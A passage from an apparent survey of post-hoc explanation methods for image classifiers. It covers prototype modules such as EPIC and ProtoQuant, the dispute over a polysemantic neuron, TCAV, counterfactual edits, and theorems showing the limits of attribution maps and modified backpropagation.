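The gradient in step 3 is very weak by the time it reaches the steering numbers, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a more direct training signal. For each blank, the module tracks the word with the best average score so far and trains the steering numbers to make BERT predict it. Using an average prevents a word from being chosen just because one picture happened to score well.

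For classes, DEXTER maximises the probability instead of the logit, so a word can also do well by lowering the logits of rival classes.

The realism of the pictures also makes them harder to interpret. Waterbirds, one of DEXTER's test datasets, was deliberately built with a link between type of bird and background. If the pictures for "waterbird" show a lake, the classifier may rely on lakes, or Stable Diffusion may tend to draw waterbirds on lakes. The high score does not distinguish these explanations, because it is for the whole picture. Generating the same birds on land and comparing the scores would distinguish them. The written report is based even less directly on the classifier, since the vision-language model has only captions.

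### Training photographs as prototypes

A module can retrieve real images instead of inventing them, for example the training photographs whose internal features are closest to those of the photograph being explained. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, do this for parts of images. They isolate several regions of the photograph, using either superpixels or the classifier's internal features, and link them to training examples. A goldfinch's wing might then appear next to wings from the training set. The display resembles ProtoPNet's, but ProtoPNet computes its logits from such comparisons, which an ordinary classifier does not make.

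*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's own computations more directly. It treats each channel of the last feature map as a possible part. To find a channel's prototypes, it adds up the channel's activations over all positions in each training photograph and takes the five photographs with the highest totals.

In an ordinary network these five photographs often seem unrelated. Borycki and colleagues attribute this to mixing, in which one visual pattern activates many channels at once. They measure it at the position where channel $k$ is most active. If $p$ is the list of all channel values at that position, then

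$$\text{purity}(I,k)=\frac{p_k}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

Purity is 1 if channel $k$ is the only active channel there, and lower if other channels are active too.

To raise purity without changing the classifier's predictions, EPIC inserts an invertible matrix $U$ and compensates for it in the final layer:

1. Multiply the list of channel values at every position by $U$, which gives a new feature map with the same number of channels.
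2. Average each new channel over all positions, as before.
3. Replace the final layer's weights $A$ with $AU^{-1}$.

Averaging and matrix multiplication can change places, so the insertion cancels out:

$$AU^{-1}\,\text{avg}(UZ)=AU^{-1}U\,\text{avg}(Z)=A\,\text{avg}(Z)$$

Only the entries of $U$ change during training. Changing $U$ can alter which photographs activate a channel most, so the module makes 20 passes over the prototypes and selects them again after every two. It starts with 100 photographs per channel and gradually reduces the number to five.

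To explain a new photograph, EPIC multiplies each channel's average by its weight for the predicted class. It then shows the channels with the largest products, along with their prototypes and boxes around the active regions.

A feature map with one position and two channels is enough to show the effect. Suppose the channel values are $(3,4)$ and the class weights are $(1,2)$. The logit is $3\times1+4\times2=11$. Now let

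$$U=\frac15\begin{bmatrix}3&4\\-4&3\end{bmatrix}$$

The new features are $(5,0)$. This $U$ is a rotation, so its inverse is its transpose, and the compensated weights are $(2.2,\,0.4)$. The logit is still 11, but the first channel's purity has risen from $3/5$ to 1.

In *EPIC*, adding the module did not change ImageNet accuracy for any of the five classifiers. ResNet-50, for example, scored 80.8% with and without it. The method works only for classifiers that end with average pooling and a single linear layer, because the compensation depends on that structure.

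### One set of predictions, many sets of parts

In the original features of this example, two parts supported the class and the second supplied 8 of the 11 points. After the rotation, one part supplies everything. Another rotation, with $(1,2)/\sqrt5$ as its first row and $(-2,1)/\sqrt5$ as its second, gives yet another account:

| Features | Values | Class weights | Contributions to the logit | Purity of channel 1 |
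|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | 3 and 8 | 0.60 |
| After $U$ | (5, 0) | (2.2, 0.4) | 11 and 0 | 1.00 |
| Aligned with the class weights | (4.92, −0.89) | (2.24, 0) | 11 and 0 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the second channel has a weight of zero, so the first channel contributes the entire logit for every photograph. The first channel's prototypes would therefore be the photographs with the highest logits for the class.

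Every invertible $U$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so no test of the classifier's outputs can show which set of parts is the real one. Unchanged predictions guarantee only that the total stays the same, whereas an explanation describes how that total divides into parts. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026), a follow-up to *EPIC*, nevertheless states that unchanged predictions ensure faithfulness to the original decision process.

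Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, because the evidence does not determine a single answer. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that identifiability is critical to understanding why interpretability research is prone to false discoveries. They also note that several kinds of method produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Training $U$ on such a network would be a useful control for EPIC. If the resulting prototypes looked nearly as coherent as those from the trained classifier, their coherence would be weak evidence of what that classifier had learned.

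Purity narrows the choice of $U$ less than it seems to. A rotation can make any single list of channel values pure, as in the example. More generally, suppose a classifier has 2,048 channels, and take 2,048 image patches whose feature lists are linearly independent. The matrix with these lists as columns is invertible, and using its inverse as $U$ gives each patch its own channel with a purity of 1, whatever the patches show. Achieving high purity regardless of content is harder in EPIC because it uses five photographs per channel. High purity on photographs not used to train $U$ would be better evidence that the patterns recur.

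The network's architecture, rather than its outputs, gives a reason to prefer the original channels. In ResNet-50, the ReLU before the average pooling thresholds each original channel separately, and a rotated channel mixes these thresholded values.

The rotation also creates a problem for EPIC's ranking of channels, because channel averages are never negative after a ReLU but can be after $U$. EPIC sets negative averages to zero before ranking, so a channel with an average of −2 and a weight of −1 gets no score even though it adds 2 to the logit. Borycki and colleagues note that one could define negative prototypes in the same way as positive ones, but they use only positive ones in their explanations.

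### Generated prototypes and a replaced head

EPIC needs training photographs, which some owners, such as hospitals, may be unable to share. ProDG instead generates the prototypes with FLUX, a text-to-image model. Each channel has its own prompt, stored as adjustable numbers. Training alternates between adjusting $U$ and adjusting the prompts, both times to make the generated images purer. A similarity penalty keeps the images for one channel from all looking alike.

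The module generates images for all the class names and starts each channel's prompt from the name whose images have the highest purity for that channel. Another penalty then keeps the prompt close to that name. The prototypes therefore depend on human class names and on what FLUX tends to draw, as well as on the classifier. If a classifier had learned to rely on a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans, EPIC could retrieve scans with that label. ProDG could easily miss the label, since nothing in the class names would lead FLUX to draw it.

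*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) keeps the frozen layers up to the last feature map but replaces the classification head. The new module first learns a codebook, a list of feature vectors, or codes, that represent patterns in the training images. For a new image, it compares every position in the feature map with every code, keeps the best match for each code, and computes the logits as weighted sums of these matches. No weight is negative, so no code counts directly against a class.

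Like ProtoPNet, ProtoQuant shows the reader the scores that produce its prediction, but that prediction comes from a new classifier. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.85% to 77.86%, so the new classifier and the original must disagree on at least about 3% of photographs. ProtoQuant can be a reasonable replacement for the original, but its explanations apply only to its own decisions.

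One of its experiments also indicates how much a short explanation can leave out. On the 200 bird species, a version of ProtoQuant with a newer network was 87.76% accurate using all its prototypes. With only the ten highest-weighted prototypes per species, accuracy fell to 67.21%. The evidence for a class was spread over many prototypes, so showing only the top few would have omitted much of it. Further training raised accuracy to 86.07% but changed the classifier again.

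### Naming a channel

A reader who sees five prototypes still has to work out what they have in common. The objects in the photographs can be misleading, as with the channel that Zeiler and Fergus traced to grass. Even specialists can disagree for years about what a set of images shares, as a 2026 dispute shows. It concerned one channel, which they call a neuron, of InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet).

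*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one with several unrelated meanings. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, the neuron was not responding to a feature that cats and cars share, as far as anyone could tell. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features into the same ones. On that view, researchers need a second network to separate the features before they can study them.

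Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he describes as a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence. thezvi quotes the passage about this neuron in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata had seen the neuron's grid of images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might all show. He concluded that it was a V shape. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have that outline.

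Both readings fit the original grid, so other images have to decide between them. News reports list several:

- The neuron, numbered 4e:55, also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.
- IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces, and reports that rounded shapes push the neuron the other way.
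- It does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

The flames and the pool table are the best evidence for the V shape, because a detector of cats and cars would not be expected to respond to them. The fox and the front of the train are weaker evidence, because they look rather like a cat and the front of a car. The dobermann and the snail don't help to decide between the two readings, because they are neither cats nor cars and both readings predict no response.

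The description "V shape" may still be incomplete. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V, according to Head Topics. If a cat's face activates the neuron more than an equally sharp V made of metal or fire, fur or eyes must matter as well. Drawings that vary the angle and the texture separately could test this. Examining weaker responses would also help. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier study of InceptionV1, classified images at many levels of activation before concluding that certain neurons respond to curves and have no meaningful secondary function.

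The name a module gives a neuron affects how a reader judges the classifier. Suppose a neuron contributes to the logit for "sports car". If the module labels the neuron "cat face", the classifier seems to have made an absurd mistake, but if the label is "V shape", the same contribution looks sensible.

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. Example images can't easily settle this, because a sufficiently general description can fit almost any set of images. A name is more convincing if it predicts responses to new images, including which ones will produce no response.

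Cammarata argues more broadly that a network's own neurons are the right units to study, which would make a matrix like EPIC's $U$ unnecessary. The evidence for this is better for redesigned networks than for existing ones. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, and retraining the original design still gave messy late layers. With a changed architecture of the same size, trained on the same data, Cammarata found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Someone who must explain a classifier already in use cannot retrain it with a better architecture, so they still face the problem of unmixing its neurons.

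### Concepts that a person supplies

Instead of naming channels afterwards, a user can choose the concept first. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, which measures whether a class score is sensitive to a concept defined by example photographs. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", the module works as follows:

1. Run photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the classifier, and record the activations at one layer.
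2. Fit a linear boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept direction $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped photographs.
3. For each zebra photograph $x$, compute how fast the zebra logit rises when the activations move in that direction:

$$S(x)=\nabla h_c\big(f_\ell(x)\big)\cdot v$$

4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

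Here $f_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$, and $h_c$ is the part of the classifier from that layer to the logit. A boundary exists even between two random sets of photographs, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from chance.

Rotating the features does not affect the result, because the concept direction and the gradient rotate together. The user's photographs, rather than purity, determine the direction, so it reflects everything those photographs have in common. If most of the striped objects in them are shirts, the direction may partly represent fabric.

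TCAV also doesn't measure whether the concept is present in a given photograph. This is clearest at the average-pooled features, where the rest of the classifier is a weighted sum. With class weights of $(1,2)$ and a concept direction of $(0.6,0.8)$, $S(x)$ is $0.6+1.6=2.2$ for every image, including a picture of an empty savanna, so the TCAV score at this layer can only be 0% or 100%. In earlier layers the gradient varies between photographs, but it still measures how adding a little more of the concept would change the class score.

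*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) presents ACE, which finds the concepts automatically. ACE cuts images of a class into superpixels, enlarges each piece to full size, runs it through the classifier and groups pieces with similar activations. It then computes a TCAV score for each group. For the class "basketball", the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball.

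In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) object that ACE's superpixel algorithm ignores what the classifier has learned, so ACE explains image regions rather than internal concepts. They add that isolated pieces are probably out of distribution for a classifier trained on whole scenes. A patch of jersey that fills the frame may activate channels that a jersey on a player does not.

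### Why typical features need not be decisive

A feature can be typical of a class without helping to distinguish it from other classes. Suppose a classifier has three channels, which respond to feathers, yellow and thistles. The goldfinch weights are $(1,3,2)$ and the robin weights are $(1.2,0,0)$. Three photographs of goldfinches give these logits:

| Photograph | Feathers | Yellow | Thistles | Goldfinch logit | Robin logit |
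|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sunlight | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 4.8 |
| In shade, on a thistle | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4.8 |
| In sunlight, on a thistle | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4.8 |

Feathers are the strongest feature in every photograph and contribute the most to the goldfinch logit. They contribute even more to the robin logit, so they do not favor "goldfinch" over "robin". The yellow determines the classification in the sunlit photograph without a thistle. The thistle determines it in the shade, even if very few goldfinches in the training set sit on thistles. A page of goldfinch prototypes would be the same for all three photographs, so it would not show this difference.

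Boubekki and Clemmensen measured a similar gap in real classifiers. The final layer has one list of weights per class, and each list can mathematically serve as a prototype, since the class's logit measures how well an image's features match it. With a ResNet-34 trained on three datasets, the cosine similarity between a class's weights and the features of its images averaged only 0.46 to 0.51, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between the centre of a class's features and the features of its images averaged 0.79 to 0.93.

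Boubekki and Clemmensen conclude that the weights are poor prototypes. The weights do describe the typical image poorly, but the classifier uses them to separate classes, and the centre of a class includes much that other classes share. Replacing the final layer with one that compares features with several centres per class hardly changed test accuracy (79.1% to 78.6% on bird species). Typical features then determine the prediction, but only in the new classifier.

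An activation atlas collects activations from a very large number of images and visualises the patterns they represent. In an example with real objects from OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, an atlas for "frying pan" and "wok" suggested that the classifier associated noodles with woks. Adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the classifier 45% of the time. Noodles therefore affect the output, but the classifier might still have recognised a wok full of noodles from the shape of the pan alone.

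### Edits that change the decision

An edited photograph can show what would change the classifier's decision about that photograph. The edit has to be realistic, because tiny changes that no person would notice can also flip a label. StylEx, which Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining in Style*, uses an image generator trained specifically for the classifier:

1. An encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and a generator reconstructs the photograph from them. The generator also receives the classifier's output for the original.
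2. Training penalises differences between the photograph and its reconstruction. It also penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for the two, so that the generator learns to reproduce details that the classifier uses.
3. The generator has many internal style settings, each of which controls some aspect of the picture. The module changes one at a time and records how the classifier's output changes.
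4. It shows the settings with the largest effects as pairs of images, before and after the change.

For a classifier of cats and dogs, one setting opened the animal's mouth, which made "dog" more likely. Such results are stronger evidence than prototypes because they come from running the classifier on both images and measuring the difference in its output. Researchers have used similar edits to audit medical classifiers.

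A person still has to name the change, as with channels. A setting that opens the mouth may also lengthen the snout or alter the fur slightly, and any of these could have caused the effect. StylEx can also reveal only features that its generator can reproduce. If the generator fails to learn a faint watermark, no edit will remove it. Requiring the classifier's outputs to match makes such an omission less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training only makes the difference small on average.

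Whether an edit flips the label also depends on how much other evidence there is. In the photograph of the sunlit goldfinch without a thistle, removing the yellow lowers the goldfinch logit from 7 to 4, and the classifier switches to "robin". With a thistle in the picture, removing the yellow lowers the logit from 9 to 6, and the label stays the same. Removing only the thistle doesn't change the label either, but removing both does. The yellow adds 3 to the logit in both photographs, but a list of edits that flip the label would include it only for the first, so it helps to report the change in the logit as well.

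### Sentences about the class

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a module to write sentences such as one saying that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. The module receives features from an image classifier along with the predicted species, and it writes the sentence one word at a time. Its training loss has two parts:

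$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rel}}-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{w}\big[p(C\mid w)\big]$$

The first part of the loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{rel}}$, is low if the module gives a high probability to sentences that people wrote about the photograph. The second part rewards a generated sentence $w$ if a separate text classifier can identify the species $C$ from its words. It favours "red eye" over "white bird" because "white bird" describes many species.

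Neither part of the loss depends on what the image classifier relied on. People wrote the training sentences to describe birds, and the text classifier never receives the image. If the image classifier recognised grebes by the water around them and ignored their eyes, the module could still write that the bird is a grebe because of its red eye, and both parts of the loss would reward that sentence. The module does receive features from the image classifier, but these show at most that information about the eye is available, not that it affected the logit.

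Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations, which describe how a model reached its output, from justifications, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output, and they say they aimed for justifications. By that standard, the sentence about the grebe is good if the bird has a red eye and red eyes are typical of western grebes. The word "because" makes it easy to mistake such a sentence for a description of how the classifier reached its output.

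*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) addressed a different fault, that the sentences sometimes mentioned parts that were not in the photograph. It added a component that checks whether the image contains the parts a sentence mentions, which makes the sentences more accurate as descriptions of the bird. One could test whether they also describe the classifier by changing the eye's colour in the image and seeing whether the grebe logit falls.

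## What can be proved about attribution maps

Two attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. There is rarely a known right answer to check explanations against, so many researchers defined mathematical properties that a sensible attribution should have, called axioms, and looked for methods that satisfied them.

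### Completeness and linearity

Let $\phi_i(f)$ be the attribution of feature $i$ when a method explains the score $f(x)$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of baselines. Completeness, which integrated gradients has for a single baseline image, means in general that the attributions add up to the gap between the photograph's score and the average baseline score:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(f)=f(x)-\mathbb E_{x'\sim\mu}\,f(x')$$

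The property is also called local accuracy (*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, 2025) and efficiency (*Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*). According to the surgical study, the property is valuable because it puts attributions on roughly the same scale as the model's output. For example, if the goldfinch logit is 7 points above the baseline's and the wing's attribution is 3, a reader can say that the wing accounts for 3 of the 7 points.

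Linearity requires the attribution of a weighted sum of functions to be the weighted sum of their attributions:

$$\phi_i(af+bg)=a\,\phi_i(f)+b\,\phi_i(g)$$

If a hospital averages the logits of two networks, for example, the map for the average is the average of the two maps.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, but many other methods don't. Occlusion's attributions added up to twice the actual rise for the classifier that needs both beak and wing, and Grad-CAM's positive values can exceed the logit. The axioms also seemed to let researchers judge methods by proof instead of taste, since a method that satisfies them does so for every classifier and every image.

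One more requirement matters for what follows. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* includes it in its account of the axioms behind integrated gradients: a feature that the function ignores must get zero. Now suppose that a score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Together, the three requirements leave only one possible attribution for each feature:

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb E\,f_i(x'_i)$$

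This depends on the value of $f_i$ at the photograph and its average value over the baselines, but not on the slope of $f_i$ at the photograph.

### One attribution, two opposite behaviours

A single feature $t$ is enough to show the consequence. Let its value in the photograph be 1, and let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1. Compare two possible classifiers:

$$f(t)=t^2-t,\qquad g(t)=\tfrac12(1-t^2)$$

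| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score at $t=1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Average score over the baseline | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Attribution | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Slope at $t=1$ | 1 | −1 |
| Score at $t=1.1$ | 0.11 | −0.105 |

A reader who sees an attribution of −1/3 will probably conclude that the feature counts against the class, and that more of it would lower the score. That is true of $g$ but not of $f$, and the reader cannot tell from the score or the attribution which of the two is in use. Someone who answers "the score would rise" with probability $p$ is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1-p$, which add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

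Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this happens in general. Take two rival claims about how the output responds to a feature near the image, such as "rises" and "falls". Let $h$ be any rule that looks at the attributions and answers "rises" with some probability. Then

$$\inf_{f\ \text{rises}} h(\phi(f))\;+\;\inf_{f\ \text{falls}}\big[1-h(\phi(f))\big]\;\le\;1$$

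The first term is the rule's lowest probability of being right on any rising function, and the second is its lowest probability of being right on any falling function. Random guessing already gives a sum of 1, so in the worst case no rule based on a complete and linear attribution does better than guessing.

The proof builds pairs like $f$ and $g$:

1. Choose a function that rises in a small neighbourhood of the image and another that falls there, with the same score at the image itself.
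2. Leave both alone inside the neighbourhood, and bend them outside it until their baseline averages agree.
3. Both now have the same attributions, so any rule must treat them alike.

Step 2 requires a baseline that puts some weight outside the neighbourhood and a class of functions rich enough to allow the bending. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

The same construction shows that a map can also fail in other uses. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to finding spurious features and to recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a different decision. With the baseline above, the function $t^2-\tfrac23t$ has an attribution of zero at $t=1$, although its slope there is 4/3. A pale spot on a map therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a suspected shortcut.

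Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness and linearity. The theorem shows that these properties don't answer the question many readers want an attribution map to answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes an easy mistake in summarising the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### How much of this carries over to real classifiers

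A worst-case theorem leaves room for hope, because trained classifiers may not bend in such inconvenient ways. In the one-feature example we can work out how much bending does the damage. If the second derivative never exceeds $\beta$ in size, the attribution $\phi$ and the slope $s$ at the photograph satisfy

$$|\phi-s|\le\tfrac23\beta$$

If $\beta$ were below 1/2, an attribution of −1/3 would guarantee that the score is falling. The second derivatives of $f$ and $g$ are 2 and −1, too large in magnitude for that guarantee. For a straight line, $\beta$ is zero and the attribution equals the slope.

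Image classifiers are far from linear. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a pixel's gradient can vary widely under changes to the image too small for a person to notice, so such a guarantee is unlikely to hold for these classifiers. The bound then no longer determines whether the score rises or falls, but this doesn't make every attribution misleading.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so the worst case is just as bad for whole regions as for single pixels. The extension matters because a single pixel usually has a tiny effect, and a map that is useless for single pixels might still rank regions sensibly. However, a worst-case proof cannot show how typical that case is.

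When the score is a sum of one-feature functions and the baseline is a single image, complete attributions give the exact change in score from swapping any one feature for its baseline value. This no longer holds once features interact. The beak and the wing, for example, each got 0.4 although hiding either one alone changed nothing.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient distinguishes $f$ from $g$, with slopes of 1 and −1, but it reliably predicts whether the score will rise or fall only for sufficiently small changes to the input. How small depends on the classifier. For $f$, the gradient at $t=1$ correctly predicts that lowering $t$ to 0.9 lowers the score. It would wrongly predict the same for lowering $t$ to −1, which raises the score from 0 to 2.

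Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding what one wants to know and then running the classifier on suitable inputs. Two runs, at 0.9 and 1.1, show whether $f$ rises or falls near the photograph. If the question concerns a whole range of changes, one can sample them. If a tenth of the possible changes would break a claimed pattern, the chance that 44 random trials find none of them is less than 1%.

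Occlusion is already a direct query of this kind. It correctly measures how the classifier's output changes when a grey square covers one spot, even though it fails completeness. But a direct query requires someone to think of the question first. People often turn to a saliency map because they don't yet know what to ask, and then its most defensible use is to suggest regions to test.

*VARSHAP* (2025) tries to repair the attributions instead. It addresses the reverse of the problem above, in which two classifiers can behave identically around an image but get very different SHAP values because they differ far from it. It proposes a local attribution based on the variance of the output, which should remove the influence of distant behaviour. However, a rising line and a falling line of equal steepness have the same variance, so variance alone cannot recover the direction that separates $f$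 from $g$.

### When an explanation narrows anything down

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much anyone learns from an explanation, whatever the question. They imagine a person who knows only that the classifier belongs to some set $\mathcal F$ of functions. The person first hears its output for one input $x_0$ and then gets an explanation $\mathcal E$. Two sets describe what is still possible at each stage:

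$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F:\ g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\ \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

They call an explanation informative if the candidate classifiers that remain after it have a lower Rademacher complexity, as a set, than the candidates before it. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a set can match randomly drawn labels. If it doesn't fall, the remaining candidates are as flexible as before, and the person is no better able to tell what the classifier does on other images.

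For linear functions, the output and the gradient at one point determine the entire function, so the gradient is as informative as it could be. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is no longer informative if each function can depart from a straight line by up to some tiny amount, with arbitrarily steep wiggles, since the gradient at $x_0$ may then belong to a wiggle. The gradient is also uninformative over all differentiable functions. It becomes informative again if both the size of the gradients and how fast they change are limited.

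SHAP draws on the function's behaviour across much of the input space, which helps with shallow decision trees but not with trees of unlimited depth. The proof uses the fact that SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the function's overall average and its values at points that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$. A deep tree can satisfy the constraints on that average and those values and still fit any finite sample of other points.

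Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions tell people nothing tangible about a complex black box. Their proofs establish less than this for image classifiers. The setting is tabular data, the SHAP results concern trees, and a trained network is not an arbitrary differentiable function. Their definition also excludes facts about $x_0$ alone, such as which pixels the goldfinch logit is most sensitive to in this photograph. It describes someone without access to the weights, such as a person refused a loan, whereas an engineer with the weights already has the whole function and mainly needs a manageable summary of it.

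They do propose a practical way to help the outsider, though. A developer could report each gradient with a radius within which the explanation is stable and a limit on how quickly it changes there. They prove that this enriched gradient is informative over all differentiable functions with bounded gradients. Someone would still have to verify the developer's figures.

### Proofs about the data

Some other negative results concern a different target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that many popular methods give weight to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label. These methods include gradients, LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values.

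For example, suppose goldfinches have brighter plumage than another species, but the light varies from photo to photo. The bird's brightness in a photo is plumage plus light, and the sky's brightness is light alone. A good classifier subtracts the sky's brightness from the bird's. The sky then has a weight of −1, although its brightness alone can't be used to identify the species.

A map that marks the sky describes the classifier correctly, because changing the sky would change the score, but it is wrong about what distinguishes the two species. So these proofs show that a faithful map can mislead someone who uses it to learn about birds, and that a highlighted background is not by itself a sign of a shortcut.

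*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable across equally good models. If two channels respond to yellow in almost the same way, one trained network may rely mostly on the first and another on the second, so any single ranking must be wrong for one of the networks. A post-hoc module explains only one frozen classifier, and the result doesn't rule out a correct ranking for that classifier. But it is a reason not to treat the ranking as a finding about goldfinches.

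### Backward passes that lose the decision

Methods that alter the backward pass produce the sharpest-looking maps, but some of them provably have a more basic fault. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyzes guided backpropagation in a small convolutional network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so there is no sensible decision to explain. The paper proves that, with enough filters, the map is approximately the input image regardless of which logit is chosen.

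The reason lies in the two conditions that guided backpropagation applies at each ReLU:

1. Each filter $w$ sees a small patch $y$ of the image. The first condition keeps only the filters that responded positively to their patch.
2. Random filters point in every direction, but those that respond positively to a patch lean towards it. When one averages them, the rest cancels:

$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w^\top y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

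3. The second condition drops negative signals from the logit, so the filters add up instead of cancelling one another.
4. Putting all the patches back in their places gives a picture of the photograph.

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. By the formula, every patch comes back at the same strength, however faint it was, so "recovery" is a loose term. In the same network, the plain gradient keeps the negative signals and gives pure noise, which looks worse but is more accurate. Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in the theorem's proof.

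Small filters also affect how clear the picture is. A random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture of a cat than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units. A viewer would naturally credit the clear picture to what the network had learned about cats, even though the network was untrained.

For trained networks the argument is only approximate. Their early filters respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the map looks like a cleaned-up drawing of the scene. This filtering depends on training but hardly at all on the class. Nie and colleagues made a slight change to a photograph of a panda that caused VGG-16 to label it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

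Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different fault in the versions of LRP that pass back only positive contributions. At each layer, these versions multiply the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying any vector of relevances by this matrix gives a multiple of $c$, so in the limit the layers nearest the output can change the map's scale but not its pattern.

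Two units per layer are enough to watch this happen. Suppose each layer sends 70% of a unit's relevance straight back and 30% to its neighbour:

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

If (1, 0) stands for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", the two maps are nearly identical after five layers. On VGG-16, the positive-only rule also gave almost the same map for a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel in one photograph.

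Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes. On 200 ImageNet photographs, they started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance lists and compared the results at the early layers. Most of the altered methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. DeepLIFT and the proportional LRP rule, which both let negative contributions through, did not converge in this way. The problem doesn't arise for integrated gradients, Grad-CAM or methods that only hide parts of the image, though they may have other faults.

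A common compromise uses the proportional rule in the last layers and a rule that gives more weight to positive contributions in the convolutional ones. With VGG-16, this made the map respond to the later layers, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole areas without changing the fine detail within them. A reader could trust such a map's rough location more than its outlines, even though the outlines make it look convincing.

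*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) partly defends these maps. It argues that they show which information from the image the network used, and that people are wrong to read them as scores for the inputs. It also points out that the methods have helped to find spurious correlations. This is compatible with the proofs, since a watermark whose edges pass through the filters would appear in the map. But if the watermark appears equally for every class, the map doesn't show which class it favours.

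### Can a separate explanation be wholly faithful?

Rudin argues that an explanation matching the classifier completely would be the classifier itself, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem about any particular method. If a module is right 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and a person relying on an explanation usually can't tell whether it is one of them.

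Rudin adds that even agreement on outputs would not be enough. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists fitted a model to the scores, with race as one of its inputs, and inferred that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, could have produced the same fit.

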